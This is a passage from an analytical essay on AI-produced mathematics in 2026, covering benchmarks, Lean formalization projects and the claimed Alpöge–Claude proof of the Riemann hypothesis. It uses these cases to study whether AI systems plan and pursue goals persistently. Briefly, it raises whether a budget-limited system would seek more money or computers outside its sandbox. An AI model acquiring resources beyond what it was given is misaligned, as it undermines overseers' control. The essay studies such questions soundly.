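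The most famous claims therefore need separate treatment. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that for certain puzzles it is extremely hard to tell whether nearly all the constraints can be satisfied or hardly any. Mathematicians had not confirmed the proof when the article appeared. A correct proof would be a much larger advance in complexity theory than the August result on the permanent, so the claim needs stronger confirmation.

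The release reportedly also includes improved computer algorithms, and how to verify them depends on the claim. Anyone can check a new algorithm for multiplying matrices of a fixed size, such as AlphaEvolve's algorithm with 48 multiplications, by expanding the formulas. A claim that matrices of every size can be multiplied faster needs a general proof, because running the method on examples cannot cover every size.

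OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. Two of the best-known results, one about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and one about a case of the Hodge conjecture, did not follow the usual procedure. OpenAI did not publish its prompts. Sutherland says that people should treat the claim as unverified until they can use the model to replicate the results.

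Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the release, because the questions were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. They suggested that the model itself had posed them. Scientific American asked OpenAI about this and got no answer. If the mathematicians are right, the release includes evidence about choosing problems as well as proving things, but nobody outside the company can yet separate the two kinds of evidence.

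### Planning inside a single answer

A model that proves a theorem after one prompt does not need repeated reminders of the goal or a memory that lasts between sessions. A system can therefore solve a famous open problem without being an agent that works for months. The unit distance disproof is better evidence for this than the October manuscripts, because OpenAI has said more about how the model produced it and outside experts have examined some of its reasoning.

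The model's reasoning looks much like planning. Alon and colleagues quote a passage in which it considers that the best arrangements of points might involve numbers of enormous degree, which come from very large number systems. The passage suggests that this might be "a source of possible counterexamples" and concludes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." The model had identified an approach and a reason to expect it to be productive, which is consequentialist planning on a small scale.

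The mathematician Arul Shankar noticed that the model spent most of its reasoning looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. He says it moved quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics. When it reached the crucial idea, in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", it became methodical and worked toward the proof. Schoenfeld's recordings of a mathematician at work show much the same pattern.

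The model also chose between routes by considering where they would lead. Its proof used one type of tower of number systems, and in one line of its reasoning it mentioned possible "nuisances" with another type. The experts later found that the other type is slightly simpler, so the obstacle the model expected and avoided turned out not to matter much.

In all of these examples, the reasoning stays within the task. It is about number systems and proofs, and nothing that Alon and colleagues quote concerns computing power, OpenAI or the people who would read the answer. But they quote only a few lines, and OpenAI published only an abridged version of the reasoning. For the October release, it published shortened summaries for ten of the 372 families. The August results came with a model's narration of its thinking, which can leave out dead ends, as a finished paper can.

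Even a full transcript might understate how much a model plans. Gowers raises the possibility that a lot of additional thinking goes on behind each step that the model writes down. A transcript could also overstate the planning, because a model that has learned from human mathematicians may write "let us try" without having compared the alternatives.

A short running time does not rule out a long plan. Soares's argument is about projects that take people months or years, and a model might fit a comparable number of steps into three hours. The number of intermediate goals a model sets, abandons and returns to would be a better measure of its planning than its running time or the number of prompts people give it. OpenAI could count these goals in its records and compare successful attempts at the unit distance problem with the roughly equal number that failed.

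## What research-level benchmarks measure

OpenAI has published much more about its models' successes than about their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote Tao making the same complaint about the whole field at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Tao also objected that people often don't disclose how much an AI result cost or how far mathematicians steered the model, and that it is often unclear how much of the answer was already in print. A benchmark addresses most of these complaints because its organizers set the problems, budget and rules before any system starts.

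Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organization that tracks AI progress, runs several benchmarks of advanced mathematics, including FrontierMath Tier 4 and FrontierMath Erdős. A group of mathematicians runs another, First Proof.

| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | First Proof (October 2026) | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who poses the question | Mathematicians, who write it for the test | Mathematicians, who met it in their own research | Mostly Erdős; Bloom made the selection |
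| Does anyone know the answer? | Yes | Yes, with a proof of at most 12 pages | No |
| What the system receives | A question with a definite answer | Ten questions | A statement in Lean, with software and a library of papers |
| What counts as success | The right answer | A proof that referees accept | A Lean proof of the statement or of its negation |
| Budget | Depends on the model's effort setting | 24 hours for all ten | 300 dollars and 72 hours per problem |
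| What the test leaves out | Proof, choosing questions, theory | Choosing questions, long proofs, theory | Choosing questions, partial results, theory |

### Hard questions with known answers

The best AI system solved about 5 percent of the 50 Tier 4 problems when Epoch launched them in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, which means that it can no longer separate strong systems from stronger ones. QbitAI (2026) reports both scores in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

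The scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch corrected 135 problems across all of FrontierMath's tiers in June 2026 and removed twelve, according to Digital Applied (2026). That left 338 problems, so about 42 percent of the original 350 had been faulty. If faults were equally common in Tier 4, a perfect system could still have scored nearly 60 percent in 2025, so most of the rise reflects better systems. The new Tier 4 has 43 problems, of which two are public, and the main scores use only the private ones, according to systems-analysis.ru. Astra's score is therefore consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41.

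These questions are far harder than Olympiad problems, but they resemble them in most of the ways that matter here. Someone else chose the question, knows that it has an answer, and has written it so that a program can check the answer. The system cannot change the question and, unlike an Olympiad contestant, doesn't have to supply a proof. Gowers's childhood experiment with repeated differences shows how much a test can miss by checking only the answer. Suppose the question were which number fills the constant row for twentieth powers. A system could work out that squares give 2, cubes 6 and fourth powers 24, guess that the answer is $20!$, and get full marks without working out why the pattern holds.

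Some Tier 4 problems may still require a long chain of intermediate goals. The score doesn't show which ones do, or whether a system took a shortcut.

### First Proof

The task in First Proof is to prove statements that came up in real research. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the project, proposes using questions that mathematicians have already answered but not yet posted online. In February the organizers published ten such questions, encrypted the answers and gave everyone a week to solve them. They had no formal grading scheme.

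The results were hard to interpret. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that public models had solved only two of the ten problems in the organizers' own trials. OpenAI first thought that an internal model had probably solved five, then six, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of those solutions. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that for some problems a person had picked the best of a few attempts. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, an outside team, describe solving two problems, pending an audit, in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*. Together, AI systems solved at least six, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, but the organizers couldn't always tell how much people had helped.

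For the next round, in June, the organizers ran four systems themselves, with no human help after the start. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that about 30 specialists graded 39 proofs without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, counts six or seven correct answers for the best system. The organizers had tried the problems on several models beforehand, none of which solved any of the final ten. The scores therefore show how far the four systems improved on the results of those brief trials, and a random sample of research lemmas might have been easier.

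An unpublished question can still have a published idea behind it. Richard Schwartz spent about four years, off and on, proving how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. For First Proof, he restated the question for a different kind of map so that nobody could just quote his theorem. Three systems passed by translating his proof into the new setting, and two of them reused his labels for the parts of the figure without citing his paper. Recognizing which proof was relevant and adapting it is real mathematical work, but Schwartz had already found the central idea.

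Another problem left the solver more choice. Suppose that some weights add up to 1, and we keep each one independently with probability $p$. For which $p$ is the chance that the kept weights total at least $p$ always at least $p$ itself? It fails at $p = 0.4$, for instance. With three equal weights we need to keep at least two, and the chance of that is

$$3(0.4)^2(0.6) + (0.4)^3 = 0.352.$$

The mathematicians who posed the problem had answered it only for $p$ up to $10^{-46}$, using a link they noticed to a conjecture about sums of numbers. A system called ProofCouncil did not find this link, but it proved that the inequality holds when $p$ is $1/k$ for a whole number $k$, or $2/k$ for $k$ of at least 6, and fails for every $p$ above $1/3$ except $1/2$ and 1. Referees accepted the proof and thought part of it was new. Because no complete answer was within reach, ProofCouncil had to choose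 a partial result it could prove, which is a small part of choosing a question.

The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Larry Guth's problem on stretching four-dimensional boxes took him about two weeks, at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it. A problem about random heat flow took three specialists four to five weeks, but one system solved it by a new method that impressed the referees. This matters for Soares's argument, which is about projects that take people a long time.

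### The October round

The third round allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and scored each answer from −1 to 1, so a bad proof scored worse than no proof. A score of 0.5 counted as correct. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind each system, and *From Solvers to Research* gives the number of passes.

| System | Models it used | Correct out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, Astra Pro and three models from other companies | 9 |
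| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

For every problem, at least one system gave a correct answer. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each improved by two since June, but *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the rounds into one success rate because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

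First Proof (2026) reports that Astra's run cost $36 and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. That is about $5 per correct answer for Astra and $210 for ProofCouncil, whose two additional correct answers cost more than $900 each. A scaffold doesn't always help, though, since MerLean also used Astra and got three fewer answers right than Astra did alone.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege declined to answer five problems and got three of its other five right. If a proof scores 1 with probability $p$ and −1 otherwise, its expected score is $2p - 1$, so submitting it raises the expected total only when $p$ is above one half. Holding back a doubtful proof because it would probably lose points is consequentialist planning inside the task. But a fixed rule in the scaffold, such as never submitting a proof that fails a check,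 would look the same from outside.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

FrontierMath Erdős is further removed from competition problems, because nobody knew the answers when the test began. Bloom picked the problems from the 652 open on his site in August 2026, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones, whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had written them. His selection became 68 formal conjectures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives his rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

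Each system works without internet access, using Lean, computer algebra software and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It can also keep a to-do list, store notes and delegate work to subagents. In earlier tests for *OEIS Open*, neither this more elaborate scaffold nor the papers improved accuracy over a basic agent. A lack of planning software outside the model doesn't seem to have limited accuracy in those tests, although a model can also plan in its own reasoning.

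In September Epoch reported one attempt per conjecture by each of five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, disproving problem 74 for 218 dollars and proving problem 126 for 247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. If each of Astra's other 66 attempts cost 300 dollars, the average cost per solved problem was

$$\frac{66 \times 300 + 218 + 247}{2} \approx 10{,}100 \text{ dollars.}$$

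The attempts cost more than that. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered the attempts at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had used $545 to $572. One attempt disproved problem 1 for $405, but Epoch left it out of the score because it was over the limit. At Astra's actual prices, the run used about $37,000 of computing for three solutions, or a little over $12,000 each.

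Astra could see a running total of its spending, and Adamczewski and Bloom say it paced its work by this misleading figure. Astra was apparently planning how to use a resource, but one its task had given it. The test can't show whether a stuck system would look for more money or computers elsewhere, because the container has no network access.

Epoch made further attempts with larger budgets and varying scaffolds, which raised Astra's total from two solved problems to five. Computing for all the attempts cost over $220,000, or over $44,000 per solved problem. The three additional solutions cost about $200,000, or roughly $67,000 each.

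| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | 405 and 1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | 47 to 271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | 154 to 249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | 363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | 617 |

These averages describe Bloom's list as a whole more than any single problem on it. The six disproofs of problem 74 cost about $160 each, while 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures produced nothing.

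### Why some attempts succeed and others fail

Problem 74 is about graphs that are nearly two-colorable, meaning we can make any $n$ of their points two-colorable by deleting at most $f(n)$ lines. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could need infinitely many colors, however slowly $f$ grows. Astra showed that three colors always suffice if $f$ grows slowly enough.

Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, that every graph with $n$ points and more than $(k-2)n/2$ lines contains every tree with $k$ points, where $n$ is at least $k$. A tree is a connected graph without cycles. The limit can't be lower when $k = 4$, because separate triangles with $n$ points in total have exactly $n$ lines and contain no tree with four points.

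For each ordering of the $n$ points, Astra's proof counts the lines that meet the first point. These counts add up to $2m(n-1)!$, where $m$ is the number of lines in the graph. An inductive argument shows that the total would be at most $(k-2)\,n!$ if the graph did not contain some tree with $k$ points. Dividing by $(n-1)!$ would then give $2m \le (k-2)n$, which contradicts the assumption about the number of lines.

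Adamczewski and Bloom call this proof "surprisingly short and elegant", yet two of Astra's three attempts failed. The proof needs one unusual idea and relatively little work afterward, so the failed attempts seem more likely to have missed the idea than to have lost track of a long plan. They could also have found the argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean. By Gowers's measure of difficulty, the hints for this proof would be short but hard to guess.

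On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. Soares's behaviorist test is whether a system reaches the same result by different routes, and here that happened entirely within the task. But it may only mean that these problems had several solutions that were easy to find.

With so few attempts, even the contrast between six out of six and one out of three could be luck. If all nine attempts had been equally likely to succeed, both failures would have fallen on problem 548 about one time in twelve. The attempts also differed in budget and scaffold. A system that solves a problem one time in three will fail three times in a row about 30 percent of the time, so Astra may be able to solve some of the conjectures it failed on. Its official score of two is probably more stable than this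 suggests, because its successes on problems 74 and 126 all cost less than 300 dollars, while those on the other three problems all cost more.

By October 29, after about two months, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter of a list that Bloom had chosen for its difficulty, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's October release settled many of them at once. Solutions from outside Epoch did not have to stay within its budget, so they don't show how often a system would succeed under the benchmark's rules.

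Percentages from different lists are also hard to compare. In January, a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed a success rate of one to two percent, mostly on easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Astra's 3 percent is only slightly higher, but Bloom had picked some of the hardest problems left.

### What counts as progress on an open problem

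FrontierMath Erdős gives no credit for partial results. Polymath5 showed that it was enough to settle Erdős's question for a special kind of sequence, an important advance that would have scored zero. Requiring proofs in Lean can also hide mathematical ability. The model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, but one full Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the proof used.

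Other benchmarks avoid Lean by asking for an object that a program can check, such as an arrangement of spheres. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss two of these, HorizonMath (101 problems) and Epoch's own FrontierMath: Open Problems (50 problems). Most research questions don't have answers of this kind. Epoch estimates that 10 to 40 percent of its 50 problems can't be solved in the required form, and in July 2026 it removed two because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions.

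*OpenProblemBench* (2026) rewards partial progress. Four language models read each attempt and rate any partial result as trivial, nontrivial or a breakthrough. The value of these ratings depends on how well models can find mistakes. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested an automatic checker on proofs from First Proof's June round, leaving out the system with the most errors. The checker found 66 percent of the errors that referees had found, and about a quarter of the errors it reported matched none of the referees'. Human referees are better but scarce. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organizers, told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the June round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

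Even formal results need some interpretation. In May, Google DeepMind's agent resolved nine formal statements that were counted as nine open Erdős problems. The statements came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of those unambiguously resolved.

### Testing the choice of questions

None of these benchmarks tests whether a system can find a question worth answering. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but say they have no concrete proposals for measuring it. Adamczewski and Bloom make the same point about their own test, citing Litt's remark that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

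Barkeshli and colleagues attempted such a measure by asking several language models to rate existing discovery systems against the group's ten criteria for autonomous discovery. One criterion is that something independent, such as human evaluation, should confirm a system's choice of discoveries, and ratings by language models are a weak substitute for that. Kambhamettu and colleagues' blind comparison of conjectures was closer to a controlled test, but it included no conjectures written by people.

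A better benchmark would give the system a body of literature instead of a question and let it propose only a few questions of its own, so that it has to choose. Mathematicians would judge these alongside questions from other mathematicians, without knowing which came from the system. To find out whether a question is fruitful, the organizers would have to wait years or use older literature. They could, for instance, supply papers up to 2022 and check whether the system's questions anticipated later work. But current models have already been trained on later work, so a fair test would need a model trained only on older text.

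New definitions may be easier to test, because a prover can try the same problems with and without them. Barkeshli and colleagues similarly suggest measuring how much a new concept shortens existing proofs. If a definition raised Astra's success rate on a problem like 548 from one third to two thirds, showing this reliably would take about 35 attempts with the definition and 35 without. At Astra's prices, this would cost around $30,000 for a single problem. The test would also favor definitions that help a machine find proofs, which don't necessarily help people understand a subject.

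## Formalization and proof projects that run for weeks

FrontierMath Erdős gives a system at most 72 hours on a problem, whereas Soares's argument is about projects that take far longer. The closest mathematical equivalent is a large formalization, in which people or AI systems spend days or weeks turning a long proof into Lean code. The result can have thousands of steps that all have to fit together, so the project may need someone who keeps the goal in mind from beginning to end, depending on how the team divides the work.

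### Splitting a proof into a graph

Most teams start from a *lemma graph*, often called a blueprint, which lists every intermediate result and records which other results its proof uses. A graph for the theorem that there is no largest prime could have just three entries:

| Entry | Statement | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Every positive whole number has a prime factor | Nothing |
| B | No prime up to $n$ divides $n! + 1$ | Nothing |
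| Theorem | For every $n$ there is a prime larger than $n$ | A and B |

The team first writes the three statements in Lean, with the placeholder "sorry" where each proof should go. Someone can then immediately prove the theorem from A and B, since $n! + 1$ has a prime factor by A, and that factor is larger than $n$ by B. Lean can check this proof before anyone has proved A or B.

A and B can go to different people or different model calls, and whoever works on one doesn't need to know what the theorem is. But A can't be proved as stated, because 1 has no prime factor. Restricting A to numbers greater than 1 fixes this. Lean then rejects the proof of the theorem until someone adds a line showing that $n! + 1$ is greater than 1, but B doesn't need to change. In a graph with thousands of entries, Lean finds the proofs that a change has broken, and the team can leave the rest alone.

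People work this way too. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where mathematicians formalized the prime number theorem. They spent five eight-hour days closing the remaining goals one by one, until one of them "just put in the last step".

A language model carries no information from one call to the next unless the scaffold puts it in the prompt. In a formalization, files hold most of the information the next call needs. The code contains the statements and finished proofs, each remaining "sorry" marks a gap, and Lean's error messages show what went wrong in the last attempt. Some scaffolds also let the model keep notes on what it has tried. If a model has a plan of its own that outlasts a single call, it is most likely to be in these notes.

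### Gauss and the size of formal proofs

The company Math Inc. built an agent called Gauss for this kind of work. Its first large project was the strong prime number theorem, which estimates the number of primes up to $x$ as

$$\int_2^x \frac{dt}{\log t}, \quad \text{with an error of at most a constant times } x\,e^{-c\sqrt{\log x}}$$

for some positive $c$. Tao and Alex Kontorovich had proposed formalizing it in January 2024, and after 18 months volunteers had done part of it. In September 2025 Math Inc. announced that Gauss had finished in three weeks. Its code had about 25,000 lines, including more than 1,000 theorems and definitions. Human experts supplied an outline in ordinary language and gave the agent high-level guidance.

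Gauss then worked on Maryna Viazovska's theorem about the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions. A human team had been building the lemma graph and writing Lean code since 2024. In early 2026 Gauss completed the remaining proofs in about five days and formalized the corresponding theorem in 24 dimensions in about two weeks. The code for the two theorems totaled roughly 200,000 lines.

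In each case, people chose the theorem, and mathematicians had already proved it. Gauss had to fill in a great many details, some of them difficult, but it always had a proof to follow. Its weeks of work are therefore weak evidence that it was maintaining a goal.

Code length is no better as a measure of planning. The 1.2-million-line version of the unit distance disproof is about eighty times as long as the version that assumes two earlier theorems, mostly because it had to include background that Lean's library lacked. Large formalizations have also become much less remarkable. When Anthropic finished a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem around the start of September 2026, it "hardly caused a stir", according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

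### The arithmetic of persistence

Suppose a project has 1,000 steps, each step has a 99 percent chance of being right, and nobody checks any of them. The chance that the whole project is free of errors is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about 0.004 percent. On these figures, it seems that only an extraordinarily careful agent could complete a long project.

Now suppose that the solver is much worse and gets a step right only 30 percent of the time, but a perfect verifier checks every attempt. If the attempts are independent, a step takes $1/0.3$ attempts on average, and the project takes

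$$\frac{1000}{0.3} \approx 3{,}333$$

attempts. The total would nearly always fall between about 3,050 and 3,600. So the worse solver is practically certain to finish, and nothing in the process has to remember the goal. A short program can go down the list and try each step until the verifier accepts it.

The calculation depends heavily on the verifier's accuracy. If the verifier accepts one in a thousand bad attempts, the chance that all 1,000 accepted steps are right falls to about 10 percent. AI systems that check proofs in ordinary language make far more mistakes than that, which is a major reason these projects use Lean.

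Real lemmas also differ in difficulty. If only one in 20,000 attempts to prove a particular lemma succeeds, that lemma takes six times as many attempts as all the others combined. A mathematician would break it into easier pieces, but a solver that is good at proving lemmas may not be good at deciding where to break them.

Most importantly, the graph has to be right. No number of attempts will prove a false lemma, such as the first version of A. A fixed rule, such as abandoning a lemma after 40 failures, can detect this quite well. The chance that a provable lemma fails 40 times is $0.7^{40}$, less than one in a million, so the rule will wrongly abandon one in only about one project in 1,600. But something then has to choose a replacement, which depends on what the lemma was for. The fix for A is trivial, but in research the whole route may have to change, and a solver that is given one lemma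 at a time can't make that decision.

A long project can therefore succeed without an agent that keeps track of the goal throughout, as long as someone has already designed a good graph. Otherwise, the planning consists of designing and revising the graph.

### Alpöge's six weeks with Claude

The most famous project of this kind began without a known proof to formalize. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a feat that Yudkowsky and others had named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function of a complex number that encodes the primes. It says that all the function's zeros have real part 1/2, apart from a well-understood family, which implies that the number of primes up to $x$ never differs from the best simple estimate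 by much more than $\sqrt{x}$. Alpöge also claimed a proof of the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which play the same role for sequences such as the primes that end in 7.

Maier (2026) recounts in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Levent Alpöge's announcement was four pages long and included a timeline from October 6 to November 16. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz connects the timeline's first entry with OpenAI's October release. One of the arguments in that release reminded Alpöge of a method Sergei Stepanov had used for a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis.

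Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have in a finite number system. If there are $N$ solutions, we construct a nonzero polynomial of degree $D$ that vanishes $m$ times over at each of them. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeated ones, so

$$mN \le D, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad N \le \frac{D}{m}.$$

The limit improves as the multiplicity $m$ increases. This is difficult to use for the Riemann hypothesis because ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart of $m$.

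Alpöge says he had been combining two ideas in a toy version of the problem and steered the work toward the corresponding situation in the real one. There he and Claude tried to imitate multiplicity with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that a sum over numbers up to $X$ needed a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or about 1,000 for a sum up to a million. Maier credits Claude with the whole idea of the chain, but in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says the toy version "led us" to chains and credits Claude only with the length.

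He gives Claude generous credit for the rest. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote, as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he also admitted he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

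According to the timeline, Alpöge and Claude definitively switched to a different sum over the primes on October 20, two weeks into the project. The persistence arithmetic leaves out this revision of the plan, but the timeline entry doesn't show which of them proposed it. Claude compiled the timeline by searching through the earlier work, so the main public account of who did what comes partly from one of the two participants.

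Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student, and he worked on it throughout the six weeks. That made him an agent with a lasting aim, so the project can't show that such an agent is unnecessary. It also doesn't show that training had given Claude a lasting aim of its own, because the aim could have come from him.

### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 uncommented Lean files, with about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas. If Claude wrote all of it after October 6, it produced around 380,000 lines a day. Nobody could have read that much, and the code wouldn't fit in one prompt, so the project's state must have been mostly in files, as in other formalizations.

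On November 24 Alpöge admitted that the code "is full of garbage". The next day Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted two rewritten versions of the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives their lengths as about 300,000 lines for a readable edition and 76,000 for a compact one. The compact edition proves the same five theorems in less than half a percent of the original length. A project can evidently succeed while producing an enormous amount of unnecessary work, if a verifier accepts the parts that matter. The arithmetic predicts this result for an unreliable solver with a good checker, although a good planner in a hurry could also produce it.

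Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by an AI system. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists them: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks each step.

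Alpöge's main theorem uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, so neither he nor Claude could have tailored the definition to make the proof easier. Members of the Lean community also read the definition and confirmed that it states the classical hypothesis. To test it further, volunteers combined the proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, an equivalent statement about the sum of a number's divisors, which probably would not have worked if the hypothesis had been stated incorrectly.

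Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled all 175,187 files without errors. The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so their proofs contain no hidden assumption that the hypothesis is true. Comparison tools confirmed that the theorems match the intended statements.

Volunteers ran several kernels written by different people to guard against a bug in the kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The volunteers ran the tests on an inert export of the proof, which kept any malicious code in the original files away from the checkers.

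On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. According to Maier, a few of the slowest checks on the original files were still running the next day. The compact edition passed a complete comparison run on November 26, when six kernels accepted it. I think this is about as close as any real project has come to the perfect verifier in the arithmetic.

### A proof without an explanation

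Mathematicians know the argument's overall structure. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components, most of which help prove one difficult estimate. The estimate shows that a certain combination of sums over the primes stays below a limit of roughly $\sqrt{x}$ throughout some stretches very far along the number line. A zero of the zeta function with real part above 1/2 would make the combination exceed this limit, so none can exist. A symmetry of the function then rules out nontrivial zeros with real part below 1/2.

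Lean checked the last two parts of this map separately, with the estimate treated as an assumption. In the same way, one could prove that there is no largest prime before anyone has proved A or B. This shows where the difficulty lies, but not why the estimate is true.

Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole proof. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he originally wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but said on November 23 that this had been a joke. Rubinstein, with help from Claude and two other AI systems, wrote a 265-page guide that reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses, without fully proving any of them. Two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, followed. AI systems did much of the writing, and by the start of December no independent person had reviewed either in full, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy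 zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who finds the right volume in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote. If Thurston was right that mathematicians produce understanding, most of this project remains to be done, and a Lean checker can't determine when it is finished.

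On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a very different attempted proof, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Conrad had been reading it for months, and Vakil had not planned to release it for another year. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo himself says it is far from ready. Even if every page had a 99 percent chance of being free of errors, the chance that all 940 were would be only about 0.008 percent. Authors can often repair such errors, so the problems don't show that his approach is wrong, but they do show how much a long project depends on checking when nobody has put it into Lean.

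By December 1 nobody had documented a serious error in Alpöge's proof. Axiom Math had announced an extension to a broader family of functions, but its code assumes three outside theorems, and someone still has to confirm that the code states them correctly. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years before it awards its million-dollar prize for a solution, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

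### What would count as persistent goal pursuit

A system pursues a goal persistently if it keeps working toward the goal when nothing outside it is pushing it to continue. The best sign would be that it gives up on a failed approach and designs another for the same theorem without a person or a rule in the scaffold telling it to. Finished code contains only the approach that worked, so the evidence for this is in other records. Each sign of persistence also has a simpler explanation to rule out.

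| Sign of persistence | Where to look | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The system replaces a failed lemma graph with a new one for the same theorem | Every version of the graph, and all prompts sent before each change | A person suggested the change, or a retry limit triggered it |
| It returns to the theorem after finding an easier result | The order of the model calls, with the reasoning in each | The scaffold repeats the theorem in every prompt |
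| It writes notes about its plan, and later calls follow them | The notes, and repeat runs with the notes altered or removed | The model writes notes by habit, and later calls would have done the same without them |
| It carries on when it could have stopped | Messages from the people running it, with times | The instructions tell it to use the whole budget |

An earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis shows why the messages matter. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked Claude to try to prove it. Claude failed but found a different new result about the zeta function, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct". Claude then volunteered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a number theorist validate them. According to MindStudio, the employee was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement to keep the model working. So although Claude's offer looks like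 initiative and it apparently worked out the mathematics itself, a person supplied much of the persistence. Ending up with a different result from the one requested is sensible for a researcher but does not suggest a fixed goal.

In a fairly simple controlled test, researchers could give a system a lemma graph containing one false but plausible lemma, and a theorem that can be proved without it. They would set no retry limit and send no messages. A system that only works through the list would use its whole budget on the false lemma, while one that keeps track of the lemma's purpose would try to disprove it and then look for another proof of the theorem. Repeating the test with the theorem stated only in the first prompt would show whether the system or the scaffold was keeping track of the goal.

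Claude dated the turning points of the Riemann hypothesis project by searching the earlier work, so some record of them exists. The most useful messages would be those from just before the switch on October 20 and from November 15, when the main pieces came together. They could show whether Alpöge told Claude to change course or Claude proposed it.

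## Where the goal sits in systems made of many parts

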